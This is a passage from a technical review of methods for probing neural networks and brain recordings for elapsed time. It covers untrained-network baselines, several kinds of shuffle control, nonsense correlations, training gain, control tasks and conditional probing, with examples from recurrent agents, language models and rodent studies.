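In untrained networks, almost all units qualified as time cells and none qualified as ramping cells, whichever task supplied the input. Lin and colleagues conclude that time cells arise naturally in recurrent networks and do not necessarily indicate any calculation about time. They attribute ramping cells to learning.

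The reset probably explains much of this. Lin and colleagues set the hidden states to zero after every trial, so each unit of an untrained network relaxes towards its resting value in the same way every time. They counted a unit as a time cell if its average activity was reliable and carried more information about time than shuffled versions of it, a test the next section examines. A unit can pass without a narrow peak in the middle of the interval.

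To count as a ramping cell, a unit's activity had to have a correlation of at least 0.9 with a straight line. For a unit that relaxes over a 40-step delay, the absolute correlation is 0.46 with a decay factor of 0.5, 0.64 with 0.73, and 0.89 with 0.9. Untrained LSTM units may therefore fail the test because they relax too quickly, and initial weights with a longer memory might produce ramping cells without any learning.

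Reward discounting is also a plausible reason for training to add ramps. The agents discounted reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the value of a guaranteed reward rises almost linearly from 0.67 to 1 over the 40 steps before it arrives. Any unit that tracks this value will look like a ramping cell. When Lin and colleagues trained agents with separate networks for value and action, ramping cells appeared in the value network but were almost absent from the action network, where the units oscillated.

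The main text doesn't report decoding scores for the untrained networks, but they might well be high because the decoding test was easy. The input during the first stimulus is constant and always follows a reset, so the hidden states should be the same on every trial. A 40-step stimulus then produces only 40 distinct states, and a linear decoder on 128 units can fit any labels for so few states. Lin and colleagues also split the states at random, which would put copies of each state in both the training and test sets.

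The same repetition weakens the evidence that timing is separate from behaviour. Lin and colleagues found that a decoder trained on correct trials did equally well on incorrect trials, and inferred that the encoding of time did not determine the choice. But if the states during the first stimulus are identical on all trials, the decoder has to do equally well on both. The agents also sampled their actions from the network's output probabilities, so some errors may not reflect any difference in the hidden states.

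Huang, Lin and Richards (2022) reported a related result in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*. In agents with 512 LSTM units, a classifier identified the step within a stimulus with 99.56% accuracy and made no errors during the delay. They suggest that encoding time may be an intrinsic property of recurrent networks. They did not report an untrained control, which would have tested this directly.

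Lin and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the trained agents needed their time cells. In the first, they held chosen units at zero throughout the task, which also disturbed the remaining units through the recurrent connections. Performance fell by the same amount whether they silenced time cells, ramping cells or units chosen at random. In the second, they replayed the network's normal activity to the output layers with the chosen units set to zero, which left the other units undisturbed. The effects were again similar across the three groups, but they had to silence many more units to reduce performance.

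The difference between the two interventions is good evidence that the units matter largely through their effect on the rest of the network. The similarity between the groups is less informative because time cells and ramping cells made up much of the population, so any random selection would include many of them.

In a further experiment, the agents could move around a small arena during the delay. Units that looked like time cells and ramping cells appeared again, but shuffling the agent's location significantly reduced the information in the recurrent layer, while shuffling time did not. Much of the apparent time signal seems to have come from the agent's location.

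### Sequences built into the initial weights

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, found both time-cell sequences and ramping activity in untrained networks of a different type. In their state space model, each hidden unit is a complex number that the network multiplies by its own fixed factor at every step:

hᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ hᵢ(t)

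Each factor rotates its unit at a particular speed, and Lu and colleagues recorded the real part of the result. A unit that makes half a turn during the delay traces half a cosine wave, which has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, so the unit easily qualifies as a ramping cell. Faster units peak at different times during the delay and form a sequence.

The rotation speeds came from HiPPO, an initialisation scheme designed to keep a compressed record of past input. Lu and colleagues compared HiPPO with other initialisations on a task in which an agent had to pick the longest of three stimuli. Before and after training, they counted how many of the 30 steps in a delay had at least one active unit that peaked at that step.

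| Initial factors | Steps covered before training | Steps covered after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPPO | 13.7 | 13.5 | 88.1% |
| Evenly spaced speeds | 21.0 | 8.5 | 65.6% |
| Random complex numbers | 2.1 | 2.6 | 86.9% |
| Decay without rotation | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.8% |

Training hardly changed the HiPPO network's coverage. Evenly spaced speeds produced the fullest sequences before training but the worst performance afterwards. Two networks with almost no sequence performed nearly as well as the HiPPO network, so an agent evidently does not need a sequence of time cells to solve this task.

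In these comparisons, training could change all the weights. The rotation factors changed by about 9% of their initial size in the HiPPO network and by 115% in the random network. The input and readout weights changed substantially in both. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the rotation factors and input weights at their initial values and trained only the readout. Accuracy was 50.4% for the HiPPO network and 34.1% for the random network, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

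Lu and colleagues infer that the hidden states of the frozen random network contain too little temporal information, but a temporal probe might still find some. The readout received only spikes marking when a unit's real part crossed a threshold, which discard much of the detail in the hidden states. Counting peaks can also miss temporal information. Units that decay without rotating all peak at the first step, but if they decay at different speeds, their combined activity can indicate the elapsed time at every later step.

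In models of this kind, an untrained copy still reflects the engineers' choice of initial weights. Comparing it with a second untrained copy that has random rotation factors shows how much of the baseline comes from that choice.

### Before and after exposure in mouse visual cortex

Animals have no direct equivalent of random weights. The nearest case that Lu and colleagues mention is human brain organoids, which are small clusters of neurons grown in the laboratory. Van der Molen and colleagues observed firing sequences in organoids that had no sensory experience. In living animals, researchers can usually only compare recordings from before and after the animals learn something specific.

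In *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations*, Knudstrup, Martinez and Gavornik (2024) did this in the visual cortex of eight mice. The mice watched sequences of four striped patterns, each lasting 250 milliseconds, with 800 milliseconds of grey screen between sequences. Knudstrup and colleagues recorded before and after four days of exposure to one standard sequence.

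A linear decoder trained to sort moments of the grey period into time bins was right 23.4% of the time both before and after the exposure, compared with 3.1% by chance. The activity of some neurons ramped up towards the end of the grey period, as if in anticipation of the next sequence, but it already did so in the early trials of the first day.

The exposure did reduce the share of neurons that responded to the patterns, from 72% to 60%, and it made responses to different patterns less alike. Four days of experience changed the cortex without making time easier to decode. This fits the earlier finding that decoding improved in mice trained on a task but not in mice that were only exposed to the stimuli repeatedly. Knudstrup and colleagues did not follow individual neurons from one day to the next, so the code for time may have changed even though the two scores matched.

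The recordings also drifted over a longer timescale. Knudstrup and colleagues showed the sequences in five blocks over about half an hour, and a decoder could identify the block a response came from, with errors mostly between blocks close together in time. Possible causes of the drift include fading of the fluorescent signal, adaptation and changes in arousal. Temporal probes of long recordings need to separate this drift from time within a trial, for example by testing on blocks not used for fitting.

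### Untrained language encoders

The same problem arises in probes of recurrent layers in language networks. *Analyzing analytical methods* used classifiers to identify the phoneme (the basic speech sound) at each moment from the hidden states of networks that process speech. In a recurrent network trained to match pictures with spoken captions, the scores for the trained network and a copy with random weights were close at every layer. From this method alone, one would have concluded that learning barely affects how recurrent networks encode speech sounds.

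Phonemes were easier to identify from the higher layers of the random recurrent networks, but the score stayed flat across the layers of a random transformer. The higher recurrent layers probably did better because each layer combines the current sound with the ones just before it, which gives the classifier useful context. The transformer encoder in this study had no causal mask, so with random weights it blended the whole recording into every time step.

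When the probe instead received the average of the hidden states over a whole utterance, the trained and random recurrent networks gave clearly different results, because the random network's states averaged out to nearly zero. *Analyzing analytical methods* recommends always running the random baseline and using more than one method of analysis.

Fading memory also explains how a probe can identify earlier words from an untrained encoder. The final state contains a trace of each word, which is multiplied by the decay factor at every later step. With a forget gate of 0.5, the trace of a word ten steps back keeps 0.1% of its original strength, and with 0.73 it keeps 4%. Recent words should therefore be much easier to recover than distant ones, and plotting the probe's score against distance would show whether training has extended the memory.

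If a recurrent encoder starts each sentence from a reset state and processes one word per step, predicting sentence length from its final state means predicting the number of elapsed steps. The reset supplies a signal for this, but with standard random weights the signal will be strong only in short sentences.

Averaging the hidden states produces a longer-lasting signal. Once the sentence is much longer than the network's memory, the variance of the average falls roughly as 1/n, the same rate as with attention in an untrained transformer. A nonlinear probe could estimate the sentence's length from this variance, even though the averages are too close to zero for a phoneme classifier to use.

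A bidirectional encoder adds another cue because its backward half starts from a reset state at the end of the sentence. In a short sentence, the state at any word can therefore encode both the number of words before it and the number after it. A decoder can then recover the total length and the fraction of the sentence completed, even if the encoder is untrained.

Padding can also reveal a sentence's length. Software often adds blank tokens to short sentences so that all the sequences in a batch have the same length. If the researcher takes the hidden state after the padding, an untrained network will have relaxed towards its resting state for blank input for one step per blank token. The number of blank tokens is the padded length minus the sentence length, so the state should come from the last real word.

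## Shuffling baselines and what each one breaks

Researchers call at least five procedures a "shuffled baseline": permuting the time labels, permuting the input, permuting the stored hidden states, sliding the labels along the sequence, and training a new network on scrambled data. Random train-test splits are also called shuffling, but they aren't a baseline and can leak information between the training and test sets. On the same network and documents, one procedure can reduce a temporal probe's score to zero while another leaves it unchanged.

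### Five shuffles of one example

Take a collection of laboratory reports, each 1,000 tokens long, whose vocabulary drifts from words about methods to words about results. The network that reads them also carries a position signal, which may come from positional embeddings or from the causal mask. Each hidden state then contains two noisy readings of the time:

position reading = u + noise with variance 1

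content reading = u + noise with variance 1/3

Here u is the token's position, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the two noises are independent, the best linear probe scores

R² = S / (1 + S)

where S adds up 1/(noise variance) over the readings that still relate to time. Both readings together give 0.80, content alone 0.75 and position alone 0.50. The table shows what each shuffle does to this probe when the researcher refits it and tests it on new reports. (All the scores in this example are calculations.)

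| Procedure | What stays intact | Hypothesis it tests | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffle | Everything | | 0.80 |
| Label shuffle | The hidden states | The states have no relation to time | 0 |
| Input shuffle | The position signal and the word counts | The score does not depend on the order of the content | 0.50 |
| Permuting stored hidden states | Each state, but not their sequence | The same as for the label shuffle | 0 |
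| Circular shift of the labels | The order of the labels, except at one jump | The true alignment fits no better than others | 0.16 on average |
| Training on shuffled data | The architecture and the test reports | The score does not depend on ordered training data | Up to 0.80 |

A label shuffle randomly permutes each report's 1,000 time labels. A probe could beat this baseline using either reading, so beating it doesn't show which one the probe uses. Each report needs a different permutation, because a probe can learn a fixed one from positional embeddings.

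An input shuffle puts the tokens of each report in random order and runs the network again. Words about methods are then as likely at the end as at the start, so content no longer predicts position. The drop from 0.80 to 0.50 shows that the probe relied partly on content. The remaining 0.50 shows that some of the signal doesn't depend on content order. This isn't evidence of a learned clock, because a probe can also decode position from shuffled inputs in an untrained network with a causal mask or random positional embeddings.

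Without refitting, the original probe scores −0.16 on the shuffled reports, even though the position signal is as strong as before, because it gives the content reading three times the weight of the position reading. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.80 with the tokens' original positions and only 0.27 with their new ones. Results with and without refitting are both worth reporting, since the original probe shows which cue it relied on and the refitted probe shows what information is still available after shuffling.

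In real text, the share of tokens that repeat earlier ones rises with position even after shuffling, so a network that detects repetition still has a cue to elapsed time. Shuffled text is also unlike a language model's training data, so the model may lose a time signal that it would carry in normal text. Shuffling whole sentences disrupts the text less. If every text opens with a special marker, the marker should stay first, because moving it would change its effect on later hidden states.

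The size of the shuffled unit determines what a shuffle breaks, including in the later worked case of the shuffled novel. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a hidden state stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature becomes active. Their control joined sentences from different documents, which preserves the order within each sentence but breaks the continuity of the document. A word-level shuffle would have broken both. In both language models they studied, the alignment faded faster in the control, so some of the persistence depends on the document as a whole.

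For a probe that reads one state at a time, permuting the stored hidden states is equivalent to shuffling the labels, because either way each state is paired with a random time. It is easy to confuse with an input shuffle, since both reorder a sequence. A researcher who confuses the two may see the score fall to zero and conclude that the probe depends on ordered text, when an input shuffle would have left a score of 0.50. Permuting the states differs from a label shuffle only if the analysis uses their sequence, as when Lubana and colleagues compared neighbouring states.

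A circular shift moves all the labels along by the same number of steps and wraps those that fall off the end back to the start. If the shift is a fraction f of the report's length, the shifted labels have a correlation of

1 − 6f(1 − f)

with the true ones. Shifting every report by half its length gives −0.5, and a refitted linear probe still scores 0.20. This makes the baseline harder to beat than a label shuffle, because the labels remain mostly smooth.

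Training a second network on shuffled data prevents it from learning anything from order. But if the test reports are intact, their vocabulary still drifts and the architecture still supplies position information, so the probe may do as well as before. That would show that the probe's performance didn't depend on ordered training data, which is a different conclusion from the one an input shuffle supports.

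### A label shuffle in practice: elapsed time in video

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a label shuffle in *SyncRA*, a study of Qwen3-Omni, which processes video, sound and text together. They averaged the hidden states of one layer over intervals of roughly a second, separately for audio and video tokens. They fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict when each interval began. They trained the probe on 100 videos and tested it on 100 others, which lasted one to three minutes.

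| Predictor | Mean error from audio | Mean error from video |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with true labels | 9.0 s | 5.7 s |
| Probe with labels shuffled within each training video | 30.8 s | 31.0 s |
| Always guessing the mean training time | 29.3 s | 29.3 s |

The shuffle shows that the fitting procedure would not do this well with arbitrary labels. It adds little to the constant guess, because a probe trained on meaningless labels and tested on true times in new videos can do little more than guess the mean with some added noise. Xu and colleagues ran only one shuffle, but a gap of more than 20 seconds is too large to be due to chance.

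The control does not establish where the information comes from. Qwen3-Omni receives audio and video tokens interleaved in order of time, so a token's position in the sequence is a good indicator of elapsed time. An untrained copy of the model might carry much of that signal. Content could also help, for instance if many videos open with a title and close with credits. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model "already knows the time", but they report no untrained copy, position-only baseline or input shuffle for the time probe.

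They do compare versions of the model with different training. Fine-tuning on question answering reduced the error in decoding time from audio to 8.2 seconds. Adding their own training objective, which pulls together the hidden states of simultaneous sound and picture, reduced it to 6.7 seconds. Both gains must come from training, since the architecture and the videos stayed the same, but they are small compared with the original model's 20-second improvement over guessing.

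Xu and colleagues also manipulated the input in a related experiment that matched each audio interval to the simultaneous video interval by the similarity of their hidden states. With their training objective, the match was correct 97.1% of the time, and still 96.7% of the time when they replaced each soundtrack with one from another video. When they delayed the sound by two intervals, the audio and video states matched by their current place in the input 96.5% of the time, and by their original pairing only 0.01% of the time. These results are what a position signal should produce when the content changes.

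By contrast, the model with ordinary fine-tuning matched only 12.8% of intervals correctly on the original videos, where chance is about 1%. After the delay, 7.8% of the matches followed the current position and 7.9% followed the original pairing, so content seems to have mattered about as much as position. Replacing or delaying the soundtrack would test the time probe equally well. If the probe's error stayed at nine seconds with another video's soundtrack, the original soundtrack could not be the source of its time information.

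A good probe score for elapsed time did not guarantee that a model could use timing well. Xu and colleagues asked the models which scene was visible while someone spoke a certain phrase, then swapped sections of the soundtrack, the picture or both. The original Qwen3-Omni answered all four versions correctly for only 13% of the phrases. The probe's error of six to nine seconds may be too coarse for this task.

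### Why smooth signals need a stricter null

Label shuffles have a serious weakness when the data come from a single long recording. Neighbouring states resemble each other, as do neighbouring time labels, and two smooth series often line up by chance. Shuffling removes the smoothness from the labels, so the smooth states cannot fit them and the shuffled scores come out much too low. The video probe avoided this problem because its test videos were new.

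If a single unit's activity follows a random walk for 1,000 steps, a straight-line fit between its activity and the step number has an average R² of about 0.44. When the step numbers are shuffled, the average is 0.001. Well over 90% of such units would beat this label shuffle at the usual 5% level, even though none of them has a mechanism for tracking time.

Statisticians call these chance fits nonsense correlations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, who found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

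The same error can affect evidence that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode how rewarding each available action is. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk and paired them with unrelated sessions of a simulated animal learning to choose between two actions. The standard regression classified 42% of these neurons as encoding the value of one action, compared with slightly less than 10% expected by chance.

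It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode a value, so it flagged drifting neurons as often as genuine ones. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed alternatives that avoid the problem. When they applied one to real recordings in which earlier work had identified value-encoding neurons, they could not detect any.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten methods on simulated data with a known right answer. Each simulation had ten slowly drifting neurons, 200 trials and an unrelated behavioural variable, which either switched between two values in blocks or drifted like the neurons. The table gives the share of simulations in which each of several methods found a relationship. Cross-validation counted as finding one if the neurons improved the prediction on held-out trials at all.

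| Method | Behaviour in blocks | Drifting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| F-test that treats trials as independent | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, contiguous blocks held out | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test at the 5% level | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Harris did not test a plain label shuffle, but it relies on the same assumption as the F-test, that the time points are interchangeable. Holding out contiguous blocks is better than holding out random trials, but it does not solve the problem when all the blocks come from one session. Circular shifts also gave too many false positives. They keep the series smooth except for a jump where its end meets its beginning, and that jump makes the shifted data harder to fit.

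Harris recommends three other methods. The pseudosession method can be used when the experimenter generated one variable at random. It draws new versions of that variable from the same random process and tests whether the real one fits the neural activity better. Session permutation pairs the neural activity from one session with the behaviour from another. It needs at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. The linear shift method slides one series along the other without wrapping it round and discards the ends. It requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. On the cryptocurrency data, session permutation and the linear shift reduced false alarms to an acceptable level.

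None of the three can test a probe for time since the start of a sequence. Every sequence has the same labels (1, 2, 3, ...), so they can't be redrawn at random, and swapping them between sequences of equal length changes nothing. The linear shift fails because, if the hidden states encode time linearly, shifting the labels by ten steps only changes them by a constant, and a linear probe still fits them perfectly.

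We can check whether a probe's correlation with elapsed time is genuine by using Harris's definition, which requires one set of prediction weights to work across repeats of the experiment. Testing the probe on whole held-out sequences meets this requirement if the sequences are independent.

Time since an event is easier to test because the experimenter can randomise when the event occurs, which makes the pseudosession method work well. The experimenter draws false onset times from the same distribution, relabels the hidden states to match, and refits the probe. If the network tracks only position, the probe will score about as well with false onsets as with real ones. A clearly higher score with the real onsets shows that the states respond to the event.

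### Shuffle criteria for time cells and replay

Neuroscientists also use shuffles to decide whether an individual neuron counts as a time cell. The number of neurons that qualify can differ severalfold depending on the criterion.

In *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state*, Yuan, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had to remember their last turn in a maze during a delay of 10 or 30 seconds. For each neuron, they correlated firing over the delay between every pair of trials and took the median correlation. They then shifted the spikes of one trial in each pair by a random amount, wrapping them round the delay, and repeated this 1,000 times. A neuron counted as a time cell if its real median was higher than at least 95% of the shifted medians.

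In the main experiment's five rats, this criterion identified 15.0% to 20.0% of neurons as time cells, depending on the task condition. A criterion from an earlier study identified only 4.9% to 7.7% in the same data. Training history mattered more. In rats with less training, which Yuan and colleagues recorded with a different type of electrode, their own criterion identified 38.1% to 54.6%. Percentages of time cells are therefore hard to compare between studies, or between an animal and a network, unless the criterion and the training are the same.

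The main conclusion was the same under either criterion. Most neurons with a brief active period peaked in the first five seconds of the delay, and the activity did not help predict the rat's next turn.

The study's main text describes shuffling the time bins, but its methods section specifies a circular shift. Shuffling the bins would destroy the shape of a smooth firing profile and set a lower threshold, whereas a circular shift keeps the shape and tests only whether the neuron fires at a consistent time.

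A cell can still have consistent timing without peaking at a particular moment. Some of the time cells were silent for about the first five seconds and then fired until the end of the delay. Yuan and colleagues attribute these cells' classification as time cells almost entirely to the early silence. Neurons with a brief active period made up only 9.1% to 12.2% of the total.

The same weakness probably explains why almost every unit in Lin and colleagues' untrained agents counted as a time cell, since the units' activity relaxes just as consistently across trials after each reset. To support a claim about time cells that span an interval, a shuffle test needs a second requirement, such as that each unit is active for a limited period and peaks after the initial transient.

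Research on hippocampal replay offers a way to check whether a shuffle is strict enough. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in sequence, and during later rest they sometimes fire in the same sequence again. Researchers decide whether a burst of activity is a replay by comparing how well it follows the track with how well shuffled versions do. The shuffles in use include:

- shifting each cell's spikes circularly in time
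- shifting each cell's preferred location along the track
- shifting the decoded locations within each time bin
- permuting the order of the time bins

Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, measured how often a shuffle-based replay test accepts events that cannot be replay. They ran the test on events in which they had randomly swapped the cells' identities. To pass, an event had to score higher than 95% of its shuffled versions under each of two shuffles, one that moves the cells' preferred locations and one that permutes time bins. Of the scrambled events, 7.5% from the running sessions passed, as did 8.7% from the rest sessions afterwards. They had to tighten the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.03 to bring the rate down to 5%.

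When Takigawa and colleagues randomised the data along the same dimension as the detection shuffle, time or place, the measured false-positive rate was much too low. Such data closely resemble the shuffled versions used for comparison, so they rarely produce a detection. For temporal probes, a label shuffle should therefore be tested on smooth random sequences with no clock in them, not on data with shuffled labels. The share of these sequences that passes is an estimate of the false-positive rate.

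### Networks trained on shuffled data

A network trained on shuffled sequences still learns from them, so it is not a substitute for an untrained network. Hendrikx, Manns and colleagues, in *Transitions in event-timing responses in recurrent neural network models*, trained recurrent networks to predict the on-off pattern of a regularly repeating event. For five-layer networks, the median accuracy was 0.98 after normal training, 0.71 after training on shuffled sequences and 0.49 before any training.

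Hendrikx and colleagues found that the networks trained on shuffled data, which scored 0.71, predicted whichever state had been more common so far. That statistic survives shuffling, so the score is not evidence that the networks had learned about timing. At the moments when the event switched on or off, their accuracy was only 0.45, compared with 0.99 after normal training and 0.50 before training. These results measure prediction, not how well a probe can decode time, but a probe could also benefit from order-free statistics that a network learns from shuffled data.

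In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa on sentences with their words in random order. After fine-tuning on normal text, the models still did well on many language tasks, and some probes found grammatical information in them. This seemed to show that word order matters little in training.

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) replied in *Word Order Does Matter* that the shuffled models had retained information about the original order, and traced it to two sources. One was that the earlier work had shuffled words before splitting them into the smaller pieces that the model reads, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. A model could learn from these that neighbouring positions belong together.

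Shuffling the subword pieces closes that leak, but Abdou and colleagues still found traces of order, which they attributed to a statistical link between sentence length and word frequency. Only sentences of at least 40 tokens have a fortieth token, so words typical of long sentences are more common at late positions even after shuffling within each sentence.

Both leaks can affect an input shuffle for a temporal probe. Shuffling should come after tokenization, unless the aim is to keep larger units intact. Length matters more with whole documents, because only long ones reach position 5,000, and they may differ from short ones in genre and vocabulary. A probe could then predict position from content even after a perfect shuffle. Using documents of equal length removes this cue.

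## Measuring what training adds and whether the network uses it

The simplest way to compare a trained network with its untrained copy is to subtract one probe score from the other. The difference is misleading when the untrained score is already high, because there is little room left for improvement. Training gain divides the improvement by the room that was available:

training gain = (trained score − untrained score) / (ceiling − untrained score)

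The ceiling is the best possible score, which for R² is normally 1. If training raises R² from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, which means training closed half the gap between the starting score and the ceiling. Raising R² from 0.10 to 0.55 gives the same gain, because 0.45/0.90 is also 0.5.

With a ceiling of 1, the training gain for R² is the share of the probe's squared error that training removes. In sequences of 1,000 positions, training reduces the probe's root-mean-square error from 91 positions to 65 in the first network and from 274 to 194 in the second. The gain is the same in both networks, but only the first network's probe is much use for locating a token, so the raw scores should appear next to the gain.

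The measure becomes unreliable when scores are near the ceiling. If a trained network scores 0.985 and its untrained copies score between 0.97 and 0.99, the gain ranges from 0.5 to −0.5, depending on the copy. Errors in the labels lower the ceiling. If no probe could exceed 0.96, the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 would close 83% of the gap.

Training gain also depends on the probe. In the earlier example, training raised the linear probe's score from 0.2 to 0.9, a training gain of 0.875, but left the ReLU probe's score at 0.95, a training gain of 0.

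### Training gain in an arithmetic task

Darade and Thorat applied this measure to their networks that report one digit of N in base B. They trained three ten-layer transformers, then rebuilt each from its random seed to recover the starting weights. They fitted linear probes to the trained and untrained versions to decode B to the power D, the quotient, and the final answer.

| Quantity | Where the gain was largest | Training gain |
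|---|---|---|
| B to the power D | Token holding D, layer 0 | 98.0% |
| Quotient | Token holding D, layer 6 | 32.8% |
| Final answer | Output position, layer 9 | 89.1% |

Some quantities were nearly as decodable before training as after it. Correlation with the raw inputs N, B and D does not fully explain this, since a linear regression on them gave an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient and 0.25 for B to the power D. A random network can evidently make a nonlinear function of its input decodable by a linear probe.

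The 98% figure comes from an easy test, because the probing data contained at most ten bases. B to the power D therefore took only a few dozen values, and random splits put the same values in the training and test sets. The probe could succeed by recognising familiar combinations of B and D. The gain for the quotient is also uncertain, with a confidence interval across the three networks of 15% to 55%. Darade and Thorat also set negative gains to zero, which hides any quantity that became harder to decode after training. Before this step, the differences in R² ranged from −0.08 to 0.75.

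The swapping experiment showed that the output positions take D, but not the quotient, from this token. Darade and Thorat also blocked the output positions from attending to the token in selected layers. Blocking all ten layers cut accuracy from 99.83% to 32.06%, but blocking only layers 4 to 9 left it at 99.75%. Those layers include the one that would read the output of layer 6, where training had improved quotient decoding most, so the network hardly needed that improvement to answer correctly.

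### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained network shows how much a probe can decode without training the network, but not how much of the task the probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for memorisation with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word the same random tag every time it occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

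On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural probe reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

Giving each position a random time label, the same one in every sequence, fails as a control for testing whether a temporal probe's hidden states encode position, because the labels are themselves a function of position. A flexible enough probe can learn them from any hidden state that identifies the position.

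A linear probe's result depends on the shape of the hidden states' code for elapsed time. The table gives the R² that the best linear probe would reach on new sequences at 1,024 familiar positions, without noise. These values are calculations, not published measurements.

| How the hidden states encode position | True times | Random times | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a straight line | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
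| As random vectors with 768 entries | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| With a separate unit for each position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last network identifies every position perfectly and has no selectivity. For temporal probes, selectivity therefore measures whether the positions lie in order along an axis, and holding out positions tests that more directly. Assigning random times to words instead of positions is still useful because it shows how easily the probe could memorise which words tend to come early or late.

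A more general objection is that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A neural probe's control accuracy was 69.58% on the trained model and 45.71% on the random one, and a linear probe's was 48.75% and 35.76%. If only the probe mattered, each probe should have scored about the same on both models.

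The objection is correct, but the control is still useful. Hewitt and Liang had already found that control accuracy varied with the representation, and they used this to compare layers. A linear probe tagged words almost equally well from ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and from an untrained recurrent network (96.3%), but selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. They concluded that the probe relied more on memorised words when reading the untrained network. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so a fair comparison needs real and control scores for both the trained and the untrained network.

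### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline score can also hide information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical hidden state that identifies a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are not ambiguous, so the hidden state would score worse than the word alone, and subtraction would give a negative result even though the state adds useful information.

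Their alternative is to fit one probe to the baseline features and the hidden state together, and another to the baseline features with zeros in place of the hidden state:

conditional score = score(baseline, hidden state) − score(baseline, zeros)

The score now counts only the information the hidden state adds to the baseline, and it doesn't drop when the hidden state lacks something the baseline already provides. With the input layer as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information persisted into deeper layers of RoBERTa than subtracting the baseline's score had suggested. Only the part-of-speech information already available from the input layer faded in those layers.

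The method works well for elapsed time, with position as the baseline. In the earlier design, a tone comes at a random step within a 40-step range and the network runs for 60 steps afterwards. Position alone predicts the time since the tone with an R² of 0.69. If the hidden state stored only the step at which the tone came, it would be useless by itself for predicting elapsed time, because every onset is followed by the same 60 steps. Combined with position, it would give elapsed time exactly.

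| What the hidden state encodes | Hidden state alone | After subtracting the position baseline | Conditional on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only position | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the onset of the tone | 0 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Time since the tone | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Subtracting the baseline score would make the network that remembers the tone's onset look worse than one that ignores the tone. The conditional score correctly shows that the network that remembers the onset adds all the information about elapsed time that position lacks. It can't show that this network has computed the elapsed time, because the probe subtracts the onset from the position.

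A linear probe given position as a single number can fit only a straight-line relationship between position and the label, so a hidden state could appear to add information just by encoding a curved function of position. Giving the probe a separate indicator for each position prevents this. In the tone example, the indicators raise the position baseline only from 0.69 to 0.70, but the difference could be large for a label that levels off or repeats.

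If the label is position itself, conditioning on position leaves nothing to explain. It is better to condition on the untrained copy's hidden state for the same token, which measures what a probe of that type can decode from the trained state but not from the untrained one. The probe then takes both hidden states as input, which doubles the number of inputs, so it needs enough data to avoid overfitting.

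### Position controls in a study of reasoning

Position can also confound probes for properties other than time. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted the hidden state from each reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the hidden state.

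States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by decoding position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two control tasks. One gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real outcomes among questions at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual states. The table gives the probability that the probe ranks a successful state above a failed one, averaged over 25 tasks (guessing gives 0.5).

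| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Outcomes shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The random labels scored above 0.5 because the hidden states contain information about position. But the success rate at each position accounts for only a small part of the real score. The real probes beat the shuffled control for every task in both models, though by only 0.042 in one case.

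The shuffle also breaks the link between outcomes and questions. If most states from an easy question lead to success, a probe could beat this control by recognising easy questions, even if it can't distinguish good states from bad ones within the same chain of reasoning. Comparing states from the same question at similar positions would help rule this out.

The same shuffle also works for a probe of time since an event. In the tone example, it exchanges elapsed-time labels among sequences at the same position. A probe refitted to the shuffled labels can score at most about 0.70, the share that position explains, so any score above that with the real labels must come from information about the tone. Like session permutation, the shuffle does not affect a probe of position itself.

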